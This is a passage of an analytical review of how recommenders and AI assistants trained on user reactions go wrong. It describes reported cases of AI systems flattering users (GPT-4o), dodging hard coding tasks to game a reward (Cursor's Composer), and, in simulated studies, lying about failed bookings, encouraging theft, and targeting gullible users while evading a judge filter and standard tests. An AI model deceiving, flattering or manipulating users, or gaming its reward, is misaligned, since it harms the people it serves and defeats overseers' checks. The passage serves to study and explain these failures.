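An algorithm can show someone partisan videos because it favors them or because the person wants them. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to separate these two causes using automated accounts. They took 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each from a panel of American web users, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each history, four bots watched the first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then continued with what the real person had watched. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations. One picked the top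 video in the sidebar, another picked a random sidebar video, and the third picked a random video from the homepage.

On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people had. For the bot that always took the top sidebar video, the baseline gap was 0.029 (0.027 to 0.032), about a third of the typical spread in videos' partisan scores. The gap was wider for people who had watched more far-right videos. The recommendations also didn't lead the bots towards more extreme content over time. When other bots switched from a far-right history to a moderate one, the sidebar stopped reflecting their old habits within about 30 videos, although a few far-right videos still appeared on the homepage after 90.

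This is strong evidence against YouTube having pushed typical viewers towards extremes in early 2023. It is weaker evidence about whether YouTube had ever changed what they wanted. Hosseinmardi and colleagues count the gap between a person's viewing and the bot's viewing as that person's own preference. If years of recommendations had given someone a taste for far-right channels, the bot copying him would keep watching them, and the method would attribute all of that viewing to him. YouTube had also changed its algorithm in 2019 to reduce such content, so the result may not hold for earlier versions.

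Bot audits can't measure attitudes, because bots have none. Their results also vary with the platform and the method. *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* based its conclusion on 360 bots in six ideological groups. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* found a skew towards Republican videos and compared it with what views, likes and shares alone would predict.

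### Whether retraining or incentives play a part

None of these experiments isolates the effect of retraining. A company could do that by randomly assigning people to either a frozen copy of its feed or one that keeps retraining, then surveying both groups after a year. Gauthier and colleagues surveyed opinions once, at the end of the seven weeks, and X could have changed its algorithm during that time without telling anyone. The YouTube bot experiment came closer because the recommendations responded to each bot's growing history, but the bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days, which left YouTube little time to retrain the model that all its users share.

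An effect can grow over time without retraining. The chronological feed cut time on Facebook by 21%, whereas Eckles had expected 8%. He suggests that people who logged in less also posted less, so they got fewer likes and comments and had less reason to log in. He had not yet checked whether the decline built up this way, but if it did, people's own habits would be enough to explain it.

Gauthier and colleagues' results can be explained more simply, without assuming that X's system learned to change people because it was rewarded for doing so. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, argues that the algorithm favoured posts that attracted many reactions, which in the summer of 2023 included a lot of conservative activism.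 He thinks the change in attitudes may be a by-product of ranking for attention, and that the same kind of ranking could favour other politics in another country.

Data from February 2023 support him. Efstratiou and colleagues found that Twitter's algorithm gave right-leaning accounts extra visibility, but that the advantage disappeared once they accounted for agitating posts, verification and attention from Elon Musk. Musk's influence can't fully explain the advantage, since Twitter's own control group had shown that the ranking favoured right-leaning politicians before he bought the company. These findings concern which accounts gained visibility and don't show whether X benefited when a reader's opinions changed.

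Switching the algorithm on raised engagement, but the experiment can't show that people used X more because their opinions had changed. Twitter's 2023 formula scored each post only on predicted reactions to that post, so it didn't directly favor posts that would get fewer reactions today but lead to more next month. Choosing between competing versions of the algorithm could still have created an incentive to favor later reactions, as it did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. Checking this would require X's records of which versions it tried and why it kept the ones it did.

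## Assistants trained on user reactions in live products

Makers of chatbots and coding assistants have published more about their training than X has about its ranking. OpenAI, Meta and Cursor have each described what they rewarded, what the model then did and what they changed. The companies wrote all of these accounts themselves and decided what to leave out.

### ChatGPT starts to flatter

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI, also endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. This is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, admitted that the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*).

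By Sunday, staff watching early usage and feedback had concluded that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's update combined several changes, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a new way of using memory, and fresher data. Each had looked like an improvement by itself. OpenAI initially judged that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

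Changes that each pass testing on their own can still fail when combined, even if the tests were sound. Suppose a candid answer beats a flattering one by 0.3 points in the combined score, and each of two changes cuts that lead by 0.2. Training would still favour the candid answer by 0.1 after either change alone, but would favour the flattering one by 0.1 after both. OpenAI hasn't published the weights in its combined score, so outsiders can't tell how much of the shift came from the ratings.

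OpenAI may have already been using user ratings before the April update. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation, describes them as a regular part of how it teaches its models. The update seems to have given them a more direct role.

OpenAI's usual checks before release didn't stop the update. The offline tests had good results, but none measured sycophancy, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some of the experts who try out each model before launch said it felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong.

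The New York Times, as summarized by The Decoder, described the events as less accidental than OpenAI did. It reported that return visits had become a key measure of success at OpenAI, and that a version known internally as "HH" won the A/B tests because people who had it came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone warned that HH was sycophantic, but managers overruled the team. The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was but are otherwise compatible, since OpenAI says its A/B tests measure usage patterns, among other things.

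The April changes can't fully explain ChatGPT's flattery. By March, Altman was already getting emails about conversations in which people felt understood as never before, and the chatbot turned out to have been endorsing delusions. The version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. The Times identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The April version was in use for only a few days, so it probably accounts for few of these cases.

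OpenAI promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release. The first promise is harder to keep than it sounds, because return visits are an obvious way to measure lasting satisfaction, at least over the length of an A/B test, and HH scored best on them, if the Times is right.

*A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* argues that approving releases in this way is a form of training. In a simple kind of reinforcement learning, a reward of 1 changes the model and a reward of 0 leaves it unchanged. A company that keeps an update only if more users return does much the same, whatever the update was for. This resembles the outer selection in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. The pressure should be weak, though, because yes-or-no decisions on five major updates a year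 provide at most five bits of information, while a single training run can score more than a million answers.

### Hearts for saying goodbye

Users of Meta AI, Meta's general assistant, can press and hold a message to attach a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training the assistant to earn more of these "love reactions", which people give to about one message in a thousand.

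The team chose hearts partly because people who give them tend to come back. When a new user's rate of giving hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for a thumbs-up. These figures support the choice less than they seem to, because ten points is a hundred times the average rate of hearts. The training that worked best raised the rate by 0.028 points, which by the same formula would improve the odds of staying by about 0.02%, even if giving hearts caused people to stay.

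Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million messages, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict whether a message would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average prediction correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that Meta saw in live tests.

They then trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in the weight the reward gave to hearts. All three gave a weight of 0.7 to helpfulness and 0.3 to safety, which were scored by separate reward models trained on annotators' judgements. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers, and training moved it towards the one with the highest reward.

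| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in offline tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The live test covered about a million prompts for each version, and hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The 95% interval for the smaller gain runs from 0.7% to 19%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person may have sent many.

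Han and colleagues found the side effects by reading the answers. The version with the weight of 0.3 overused phrases like "bye, sending love!" and responded to one person's gibberish with repeated goodbyes. People often give a heart as they leave a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one, and the reward model had learned this pattern. Both versions trained on hearts also wrote about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

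The goodbyes were the most visible fault, but they explain little of the 28% gain. Even if adding "bye" doubled a message's chance of getting a heart, two more such messages in every hundred would raise the overall rate by only about 2%. Most of the gain presumably came from the assistant's more cheerful tone. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was also bad at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave justified refusals low scores because users rarely give hearts to refusals.

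Han and colleagues favour the weight of 0.1, partly because they saw no repeated goodbyes from that version. But its replies still included "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline's and asked half as many questions, so the lower weight only reduced the problem. They suggest rewarding hearts in a future version only when an answer also scores well on helpfulness.

### Version 12 of Meta's characters

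Meta also lets people create chatbot characters and share them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie and colleagues describe 15 versions of the model behind these characters and say the goal was to increase engagement. They measured breadth, which is the average share of days in a test week on which people used the characters, and depth, which is how much people used them if they used them at all.

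The main reward came from a preference model trained on annotators' choices between pairs of answers. Before each release, Meta also used a model of this kind to check how often the new version's answers scored higher than the old version's. It calculated this win rate separately for user traffic and for internal traffic from staff and contractors. Each new version then went through a seven-day A/B test.

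| Version | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.1% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
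| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Version 12, from November 2024, had the highest win rate on user traffic and the worst result for depth. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed it towards answers that the reward model scored unreliably. The fall in depth was small (interval −5.6% to −0.2%) and followed an unusually strong version. The gap between the two win rates is a clearer warning, because it suggests that the model had improved only on the kind of conversation it was trained for.

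Meta then decided to keep win rates below 65%, and ideally near 60%. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, but their results put version 14 at 68.1%. Version 11 had also been above 65%. A strict ceiling would have blocked both versions, which were two of the three most successful releases. The gap between the two win rates identifies the failed release, version 12, more clearly. It was 27 points for that version and never more than 11 for any other. However, a single failure isn't enough to set a threshold for either measure.

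Nie and colleagues also mention a surge in emoji around version 12, which they say they corrected by changing the annotators' guidelines and the training data. In their detailed results, emoji appear in 16.7% of version 12's test answers, compared with 20.2% for version 10, so emoji probably don't explain what went wrong.

Meta was aiming for engagement, so its gains aren't evidence that users were better off. Someone who spends more time talking to a chatbot character may be having more fun or may have fewer people to talk to, and it's impossible to tell which from breadth or depth. Some of the other improvements are more clearly good for users. In tests, the share of answers that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8.

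### Why Meta stopped short of training directly on reactions

Meta also built models to predict user behaviour, such as giving a thumbs-up or replying within ten minutes. Nie and colleagues decided that four biases made them unfit to use directly in reinforcement learning.

People often give a thumbs-up to a chatbot's final answer but not to its clarifying questions, so a model that predicts ratings learns to score long answers above clarifying questions. People also tend to rate at the end of a conversation, around the thank-yous and good-nights, which teaches the model to favour flattery. The same bias produced the goodbyes in Meta AI.

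The other two biases let a reward model predict ratings without judging the answer. The ratio of positive to negative ratings differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the model can predict ratings fairly well just by recognizing the use. It can also rely on the mood of earlier messages, and so give the latest answer credit for a conversation that was already going well.

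In the end, Meta used only the predictions of replies and thumbs-ups, and only in rejection sampling. In this method, a model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring step keeps the best one if it is good enough, and the chatbot learns to imitate it. User reactions still influence training, but the chatbot copies answers a model has already written instead of searching freely for whatever scores highest.

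Hearts reward a chatbot for ending the conversation, but a reward based on how likely the user is to reply encourages it to keep the conversation going, even when the user has nothing more to gain from it.

### Old reward models and new conversations

Meta's preference models also did worse on later data. One was trained on annotators' choices up to 23 September 2024. It agreed with the annotators on 72.5% of comparisons from the September batch, but on only 57.2%, 55.8% and 57.5% of those from October, November and December, when guessing would get 50%. In a harder test, where annotators chatted with the characters themselves, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to between 50.0% and 51.3%.

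At least some of this fall in accuracy is probably source shift, because users' conversations with newer versions of the chatbot supplied later prompts, and newer models could write the answers that annotators compared. But annotators, not users, supplied the labels, and Meta kept the annotators' guidelines nearly constant, so the fall can't show that users had started reacting differently.

The timing also counts against a steady shift. If the conversations had been moving further from the September data each month, accuracy should have kept falling, but the old model did as well in December as in October. A single drop would make sense if part of the September score reflected quirks of that batch, such as which annotators worked on it. The harder test can't settle this, because accuracy on it had already fallen to about the level of guessing and had no room to get worse.

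Meta could test this by having its December annotators label September conversations that it had kept out of training. If the old model still matched their labels about 72% of the time, the conversations must have changed. If it matched them less often, the labelling had changed.

A live experiment gives better evidence that old data lose their value. Meta trained two copies of the same model, one on prompts from conversations with its latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, the copy trained on newer prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. But each prompt includes the conversation so far, so the older prompts may have been outdated because of the chatbot's messages rather than the user's.

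In another Meta experiment, engineers removed emoji from everything the reward model saw, so that it couldn't favour them. The average number of emoji still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot was copying the style of its own earlier messages in the conversation. Changing the reward doesn't remove a habit already in the logs, so Meta now cleans the prompts as well.

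### Composer avoids failure by not trying

Jackson and colleagues describe how Cursor's problems with Composer came from the way the company turned user reactions into a score. Composer benefited from its habit of issuing broken commands on hard tasks because Cursor didn't score them.

Suppose an attempt scores 1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. With a 30% chance of success, trying scores −0.4 on average. A broken command scores 0, so it is better than trying on any task with less than a 50% chance of success. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as failures. A broken command then always scores −1, so trying is better whenever there is any chance of success.

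The other problem was harder to spot because the behaviour is often welcome. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made asking a worse choice than a risky edit. Without a correction, the rate of edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function, though Jackson and colleagues don't give the new formula.

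In Cursor's Tab feature, doing nothing scores 0, which limits interruptions as Cursor intended. With Composer, the same score allowed the model to avoid hard work. Scoring details also affected how often assistants asked questions. Cursor's scoring led to too many, while Meta's use of hearts and thumbs-ups discouraged them.

Cursor's *Composer 2.5* describes a more precise way to correct a single bad command, used in a later model. One error among hundreds of commands hardly affects the final reward, so during training Cursor inserts a hint, such as a list of available tools, where the mistake occurred. The hint makes a "teacher" model less likely to choose the wrong tool, and Composer learns to match the teacher's new probabilities only at that point.

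### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live products but also harder for a model to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but a programmer with work to finish is less likely to accept the result, so each attempt to cheat serves as a bug report. *AgentX* (2026), which describes an automated system for improving recommenders, treats live A/B results as decisive for a similar reason. A change can raise an internal score while making the product worse for users in the long run.

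Composer doesn't fit this argument well. Users may well have disliked the broken commands and needless questions, but the score didn't include their dislike, and monitoring revealed the fall in edits. Staff can monitor simulations too. *Cursor's Composer 2.5 Brings Smarter, More Reliable AI Coding Agents* reports that the later model found unintended shortcuts in its training tasks, which Cursor caught with monitoring tools.

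The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* gives the most direct comparison, between a version of Kuaishou's video recommender trained on a reward model's scores and one trained on users' actual reactions. The table shows how each compared with the previous OneRec on Kuaishou's main app.

| Measure | Trained on a reward model | Trained on actual reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.269% | +0.299% |
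| Likes | +6.6% | +2.4% |
| Follows | +7.3% | +2.0% |
| Comments | +15.5% | +0.9% |
| Forwards | +12.0% | +0.8% |

The version trained on actual reactions did slightly better than the version trained with a reward model on time spent in the app, which Kuaishou considers the most important measure, and clearly worse on every other measure in the table. The two versions also had different targets, so this doesn't show that either source of reward is better. The reward model combined several kinds of reaction, while the direct reward came mainly from how long people played each video. The engineers attribute the pattern to this difference. A fair test would have compared playing time itself with a reward model trained to predict it.

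Playing time is a real user reaction, but it needed correcting before it could serve as a reward, so Kuaishou's team also makes too strong a claim when it suggests that rewards based on real reactions avoid reward hacking. People can spend more minutes on a long video than on a short one without liking it more, so raw playing time would have favoured long videos. Kuaishou's own engineers therefore compared each video with others of similar length that the same person had watched, and rewarded only those in the top quarter.

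The version that Kuaishou deployed used only actual reactions. When it handled all the traffic in a test group, likes and comments rose, but views of new videos fell by 44.7% on the main app and 36.7% on the lighter one. The engineers call this fall a critical challenge. Optimizing for real reactions didn't prevent it, but the reward may not have caused it, because the test doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the new model.

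Meta's two cases show which errors live users can correct. When a reward model is wrong about how people will respond, as it was with version 12, a week of real use is enough to reveal the mistake. With hearts, the reward model was right. Training on its predictions brought in more hearts from real people, so training on the hearts themselves would have rewarded the same behaviour. Users also liked the flattering GPT-4o in the A/B test. With both hearts and GPT-4o, the problem was what people rewarded, and more accurate data on their reactions wouldn't have fixed it.

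### Where reactions are a good guide

Cursor's argument is strongest when a bad answer affects the users themselves and they notice the problem before the company records their reaction. Programming often meets these conditions, because code that doesn't run is a problem for the person who asked for it.

In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion model at the Chinese company Tencent on what programmers ended up writing. When the model makes a suggestion, the system records the code before and after the gap to be filled. Once the programmer moves on, the system takes whatever now fills the gap as the right answer, and another language model trims it to the length of a sensible suggestion.

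The acceptance rate for the model's suggestions rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Dong and colleagues attribute this to programmers correcting the model's mistakes because they are responsible for the outcome. The method also rewards the model less for pleasing people, because it trains on the corrected code instead of on approval. Acceptance is still a proxy, though, and in Cursor's Tab it rose largely because the model made fewer suggestions.

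Personal advice meets the conditions much less often. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. A language model flagged conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, take over their moral judgements or lead them to act against their own values. It flagged about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those about software. The flagged conversations received thumbs-ups more often than the baseline. This is a correlation among conversations that people chose to rate, so it can't show that the risky behaviour caused the approval.

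Some of these users later regretted sending messages that the chatbot had written for them. A rating given when the draft appeared couldn't have reflected that regret. Most users who adopted false beliefs that the chatbot endorsed kept believing them, so even a much later rating might have been positive. The study found people acting on distorted beliefs or against their values in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, although it could count only cases in which the user gave some sign of having done so.

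Experiments confirm that people often prefer flattery, up to a point. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant. When asked which one they would like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, while a third would be expected by chance. Those who chose it often said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than other participants to choose an assistant for its useful advice.

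*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) also found that people rated a more objective assistant lower. But making the ordinary assistant more sycophantic didn't significantly improve its ratings, perhaps because it was already very agreeable. If that holds more widely, training on ratings should make a blunt model agreeable but shouldn't keep making it more flattering. The excessive flattery of April 2025 would then need another explanation, such as a reward model that overestimated how much flattery people wanted, though OpenAI's account doesn't settle this.

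Users also helped expose the flattery that spring, which is a point in Cursor's favour. They did so largely by complaining after the release, although the ratings and the A/B test had suggested that people were happy. A compliment may please someone once and irritate them by the twentieth time, but a rating of a single answer records only the first impression. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of posts about ChatGPT, found that some people felt constant praise had made its feedback worthless. Others welcomed the validation, and some said it had helped their mental health. People who post about a chatbot aren't typical users, but their disagreement suggests that no single level of warmth would satisfy everyone.

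A possible newer case is less well documented. In March 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", such as promises of something the user will never believe. TechRound's *ChatGPT Has Been Flattering You And It Could Be Costing Your Business* attributes this phrasing to training that rewarded engagement. That is plausible, since cliffhangers encourage replies, but it is TechRound's inference, which OpenAI has not confirmed.

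Coding may not remain such a favourable case. Composer usually gets a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for several hours before anyone checks on them. They think feedback will then be rarer but clearer, because the user will be judging a finished result. It will also cover more code than most people will read closely. Users could then approve code with a security hole as readily as sound code, as long as the program still runs.

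## Simulated tests of manipulation learned from user approval

Training on heart reactions changed how Meta's assistant answered people in general. A chatbot that knows something about each user could also learn to give bad advice only to those who will approve of it. Because testing this on real people would mean letting a chatbot harm some of them, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

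### Training on simulated approval

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already trained to behave safely. They had another model write about 130,000 opening situations. In each round, the chatbot replied to some of these, and a language model playing the user rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs down, and discarded the rest. They trained the chatbot on these labels, then used the new version to collect the next round of conversations, and stopped when ratings levelled off.

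The conversations fell into four settings, divided into 28 sub-environments such as gambling, theft and hotel bookings. In the therapy-talk setting, people described a temptation and wanted encouragement, and the chatbot learned to give it. In one example, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling medicine from her workplace. The chatbot called her plan clever and told her to monitor the inventory so that nobody would notice.

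In the booking setting, the chatbot's tool always failed, but users couldn't see the error. The chatbot learned to say the booking had gone through, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk people out of going. In the third setting, people asked whether to try something risky, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the dangers, and more of the simulated users went ahead. On political questions, it already tended to agree with users, and training made it agree even with extreme views.

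These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. In these first runs, every simulated user was "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win their approval.

### Two users in a hundred

Williams and colleagues then made most of the therapy users harder to win over. In the overspending conversations, for example, gameable users wanted the chatbot to approve of their spending, and the others wanted it to tell them to stop. The chatbot could read notes about each user, as a product with a memory feature can. The notes described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

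Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It treated gameable users about as badly as when they made up a larger share.

Some invented approval rates show why training favours this behaviour and why an average hides it.

| How the chatbot behaves | Approval from the 98% | Approval from the 2% | Overall approval |
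|---|---|---|---|
| Careful with everyone | 70% | 40% | 69.4% |
| Harmful to everyone | 20% | 90% | 21.4% |
| Harmful only to the 2% | 70% | 90% | 70.4% |

Harming only the 2% of users who are gameable gives the highest score of the three versions, while harming everyone would ruin the score. A company comparing the first and third versions would see approval rise by one percentage point and might well release the third. If staff read 50 random conversations, they would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a gameable user. GPT-4o's flattery of users in April 2025 was easier to notice because so many people received it.

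The researchers argue in a summary on the forum LessWrong, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs*, that the number of gameable examples is probably what matters, not their share. A model can learn to talk about Paris even if very little of its training text is about Paris. If they are right, large products are more exposed than small ones. A million rated conversations would include 20,000 from a 2% minority and 1,000 from a 0.1% minority.

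### Safety data and a judge

The first remedy was to mix standard safety examples into every round of training. This reduced harm slightly in some settings but didn't help much overall, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data.

The second was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the conversations before training. In the simplest version, the researchers discarded whatever the judge flagged as harmful. They also tried giving the judge a long list of principles, having it score harm on a five-point scale, and using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every case.

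In the booking tests, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead. In one example, the flight search failed for a user who wanted to go to Bali but was nervous about the monkeys there. In its written plan, the filtered model left out the failure and proposed suggesting other dates or destinations with fewer monkeys. Users would eventually discover that a booking didn't exist, but they might never realize that the chatbot had talked them out of a trip to hide an error.

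The judge often missed this kind of steering, even though its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception. In therapy talk and political questions, it caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to produce them. The researchers suspect that among the answers that passed, the slightly more harmful ones got higher ratings, and the model learned to go further in that direction. If they are right, a company would have to remove unacceptable answers and also check whether the more harmful of the remaining ones get higher ratings.

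### Why standard tests missed it

Williams and colleagues ran two sycophancy tests and a toxicity test on the trained models. The sycophancy tests check whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests an answer, and whether it praises a poem or an argument more when the user claims to like it or to have written it. The toxicity test has the model finish sentences. After training with 2% gameable users, the therapy model scored no differently from the original on any of the three tests.

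None of these tests involved a user who seemed gullible, so they didn't trigger the harmful behaviour. Adding safety data made the tests more misleading, because it improved the therapy model's scores without reducing the harm much. One of the researchers guessed on LessWrong that adding the gullible traits to the tests would reveal much more. Running tests with each user's stored memory might be cheap enough to do regularly, but the researcher expected it to catch only some of the harm.

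Reading the model's reasoning was also an unreliable check. In an extreme case, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill the user. When the researchers asked the model to reason before answering, it advised against the drug in only one of 20 attempts. Its reasoning usually presented harmful advice as good for the user, so someone checking for openly bad intentions would have missed most cases.

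### How artificial the users were

To test whether the chatbot relied on notes telling it who was gullible, Williams and colleagues replaced that description with a favourite colour. Gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the red group even faster, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. But half the users in this experiment were gameable, so it doesn't show that an arbitrary clue is enough to find gameable users when they make up only 2% of the total.

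In another version, both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot had to infer the type of user from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others. If the same rates held with 2% gameable users, a thousand conversations would include 15 harmful ones with gameable users and 196 with people who disapproved. Training would discourage harmful behavior toward the second group, and the researchers expect the rates to depend on how common gameable users are. To target a small minority, a chatbot therefore probably needs a fairly reliable clue about which users are gameable.

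The ratings are a bigger weakness. The researchers told the simulated users what to want, and every conversation got a precise score. Real ratings are rarer and noisier. In the booking-help setting, the researchers even told the chatbot that users wouldn't know about an error unless it mentioned one, which came close to pointing out the loophole. Williams and colleagues concede that the risky-advice setting was unrealistic in assuming that people who took the risk had a good experience.

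They reply that the simulated users don't need to resemble most people. If a small minority is enough for a model to learn manipulation, it only has to be plausible that some people reward harmful answers, perhaps because they want validation or because the harm comes after they rate the answer. They also cite a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on real people's evaluations learned to mislead the evaluators. Finally, they note that some of the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging people to do serious harm came from companies known to train on user feedback. This last argument is weak, because companion apps may also attract more vulnerable people.

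The reply is a good defence of the claim that such training can produce targeted harm, which is all the researchers set out to show. It gives no estimate of how often this happens, which depends on how many real users reward harmful advice consistently enough for a model to learn from them.

### The same test on other models

Llama-3-8B, with 8 billion weights, was small even in 2024, but Williams and colleagues got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) rebuilt three of the four settings, leaving out booking help, and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. Half of the simulated users were gameable, and the researchers measured how much more harmful each model became towards those users than towards the rest.

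Larger models targeted gameable users less in therapy talk (the correlation between size and targeting was −0.84), but more in risky advice (0.81) and politics (0.72). To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues gradually made the risky-advice setting more like therapy talk. Telling the chatbot that it was a therapist removed the link between size and harm. The pattern came close to that in therapy talk only when they also stated users' traits openly and removed differences in how the two groups wrote. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit warning that someone is vulnerable, but they are also better at noticing from tone that someone wants approval. Real users' traits are seldom stated openly, so the risky-advice result is probably more relevant.

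Safety training provided some protection. In therapy talk, two models without it became about as harmful as the smallest chatbots, while similar-sized models with it showed little or no harm. But a model's initial behavior was a poor predictor of how training on user approval would change it. Three models from the same family started with no difference between the two groups of users, but differed greatly from one another after training. Of seven standard safety tests, only a sycophancy test helped much in predicting the outcome, and mainly for risky advice.

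Eshuijs and colleagues also used a gentler training method that compares five answers to the same message, which means a model can learn only from answers it already gives fairly often. Williams and colleagues instead picked the extremes from a batch of 160 conversations, so a rare harmful answer could enter the training data if it scored well. A live product with millions of conversations will also produce rare answers, and may not have the same protection against learning from them.

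All 11 models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published the same test on a leading model from 2025 or 2026. Larger models have better safety training but are also better at reading people, and the results so far don't show which has the larger effect on manipulation.

### Models trained to win an audience

In a related experiment, El and Zou (*Moloch's Bargain*, 2025) trained Qwen3-8B (released in 2025) and Llama-3.1-8B to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. Each model wrote two versions for each product, candidate or news story, and 20 simulated people chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning versions. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each version.

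When Qwen learned to write social media posts by the second method, the share of its posts with disinformation rose 188.6%, from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 to 49 posts in a test of 1,024. The trained model won 57.5% of comparisons with the original. The same training cut Llama's share from 7.78% to 5.53%, even though its posts also became more popular.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar traits instead of short biographies. Misleading sales claims and populist campaign messages still increased on average. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Some of the harm therefore depends on how researchers simulate the audience, so the results from Williams and colleagues' simulated users also call for caution.

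El and Zou also showed real people pairs of product descriptions by Llama, and the participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. This shows that success with a simulated audience can carry over to people, but it provides little evidence about whether deception won them over. Most of the gain must have come from something else, because training had raised the share of misleading pitches only from 2.28% to 2.60%, about three extra pitches in 1,024.

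### Whether real people reward flattery

Experiments with real people give mixed support to the assumption that users reward a chatbot for telling them what they want to hear. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, both in hypothetical cases and in live chats. This is consistent with *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, in which an objective assistant received lower ratings.

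However, more flattery doesn't always increase trust. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared five kinds of answer to people in personal and work conflicts, from critical to extremely flattering. Participants trusted neutral or mildly supportive answers more than critical ones, but their trust fell when answers were openly sycophantic.

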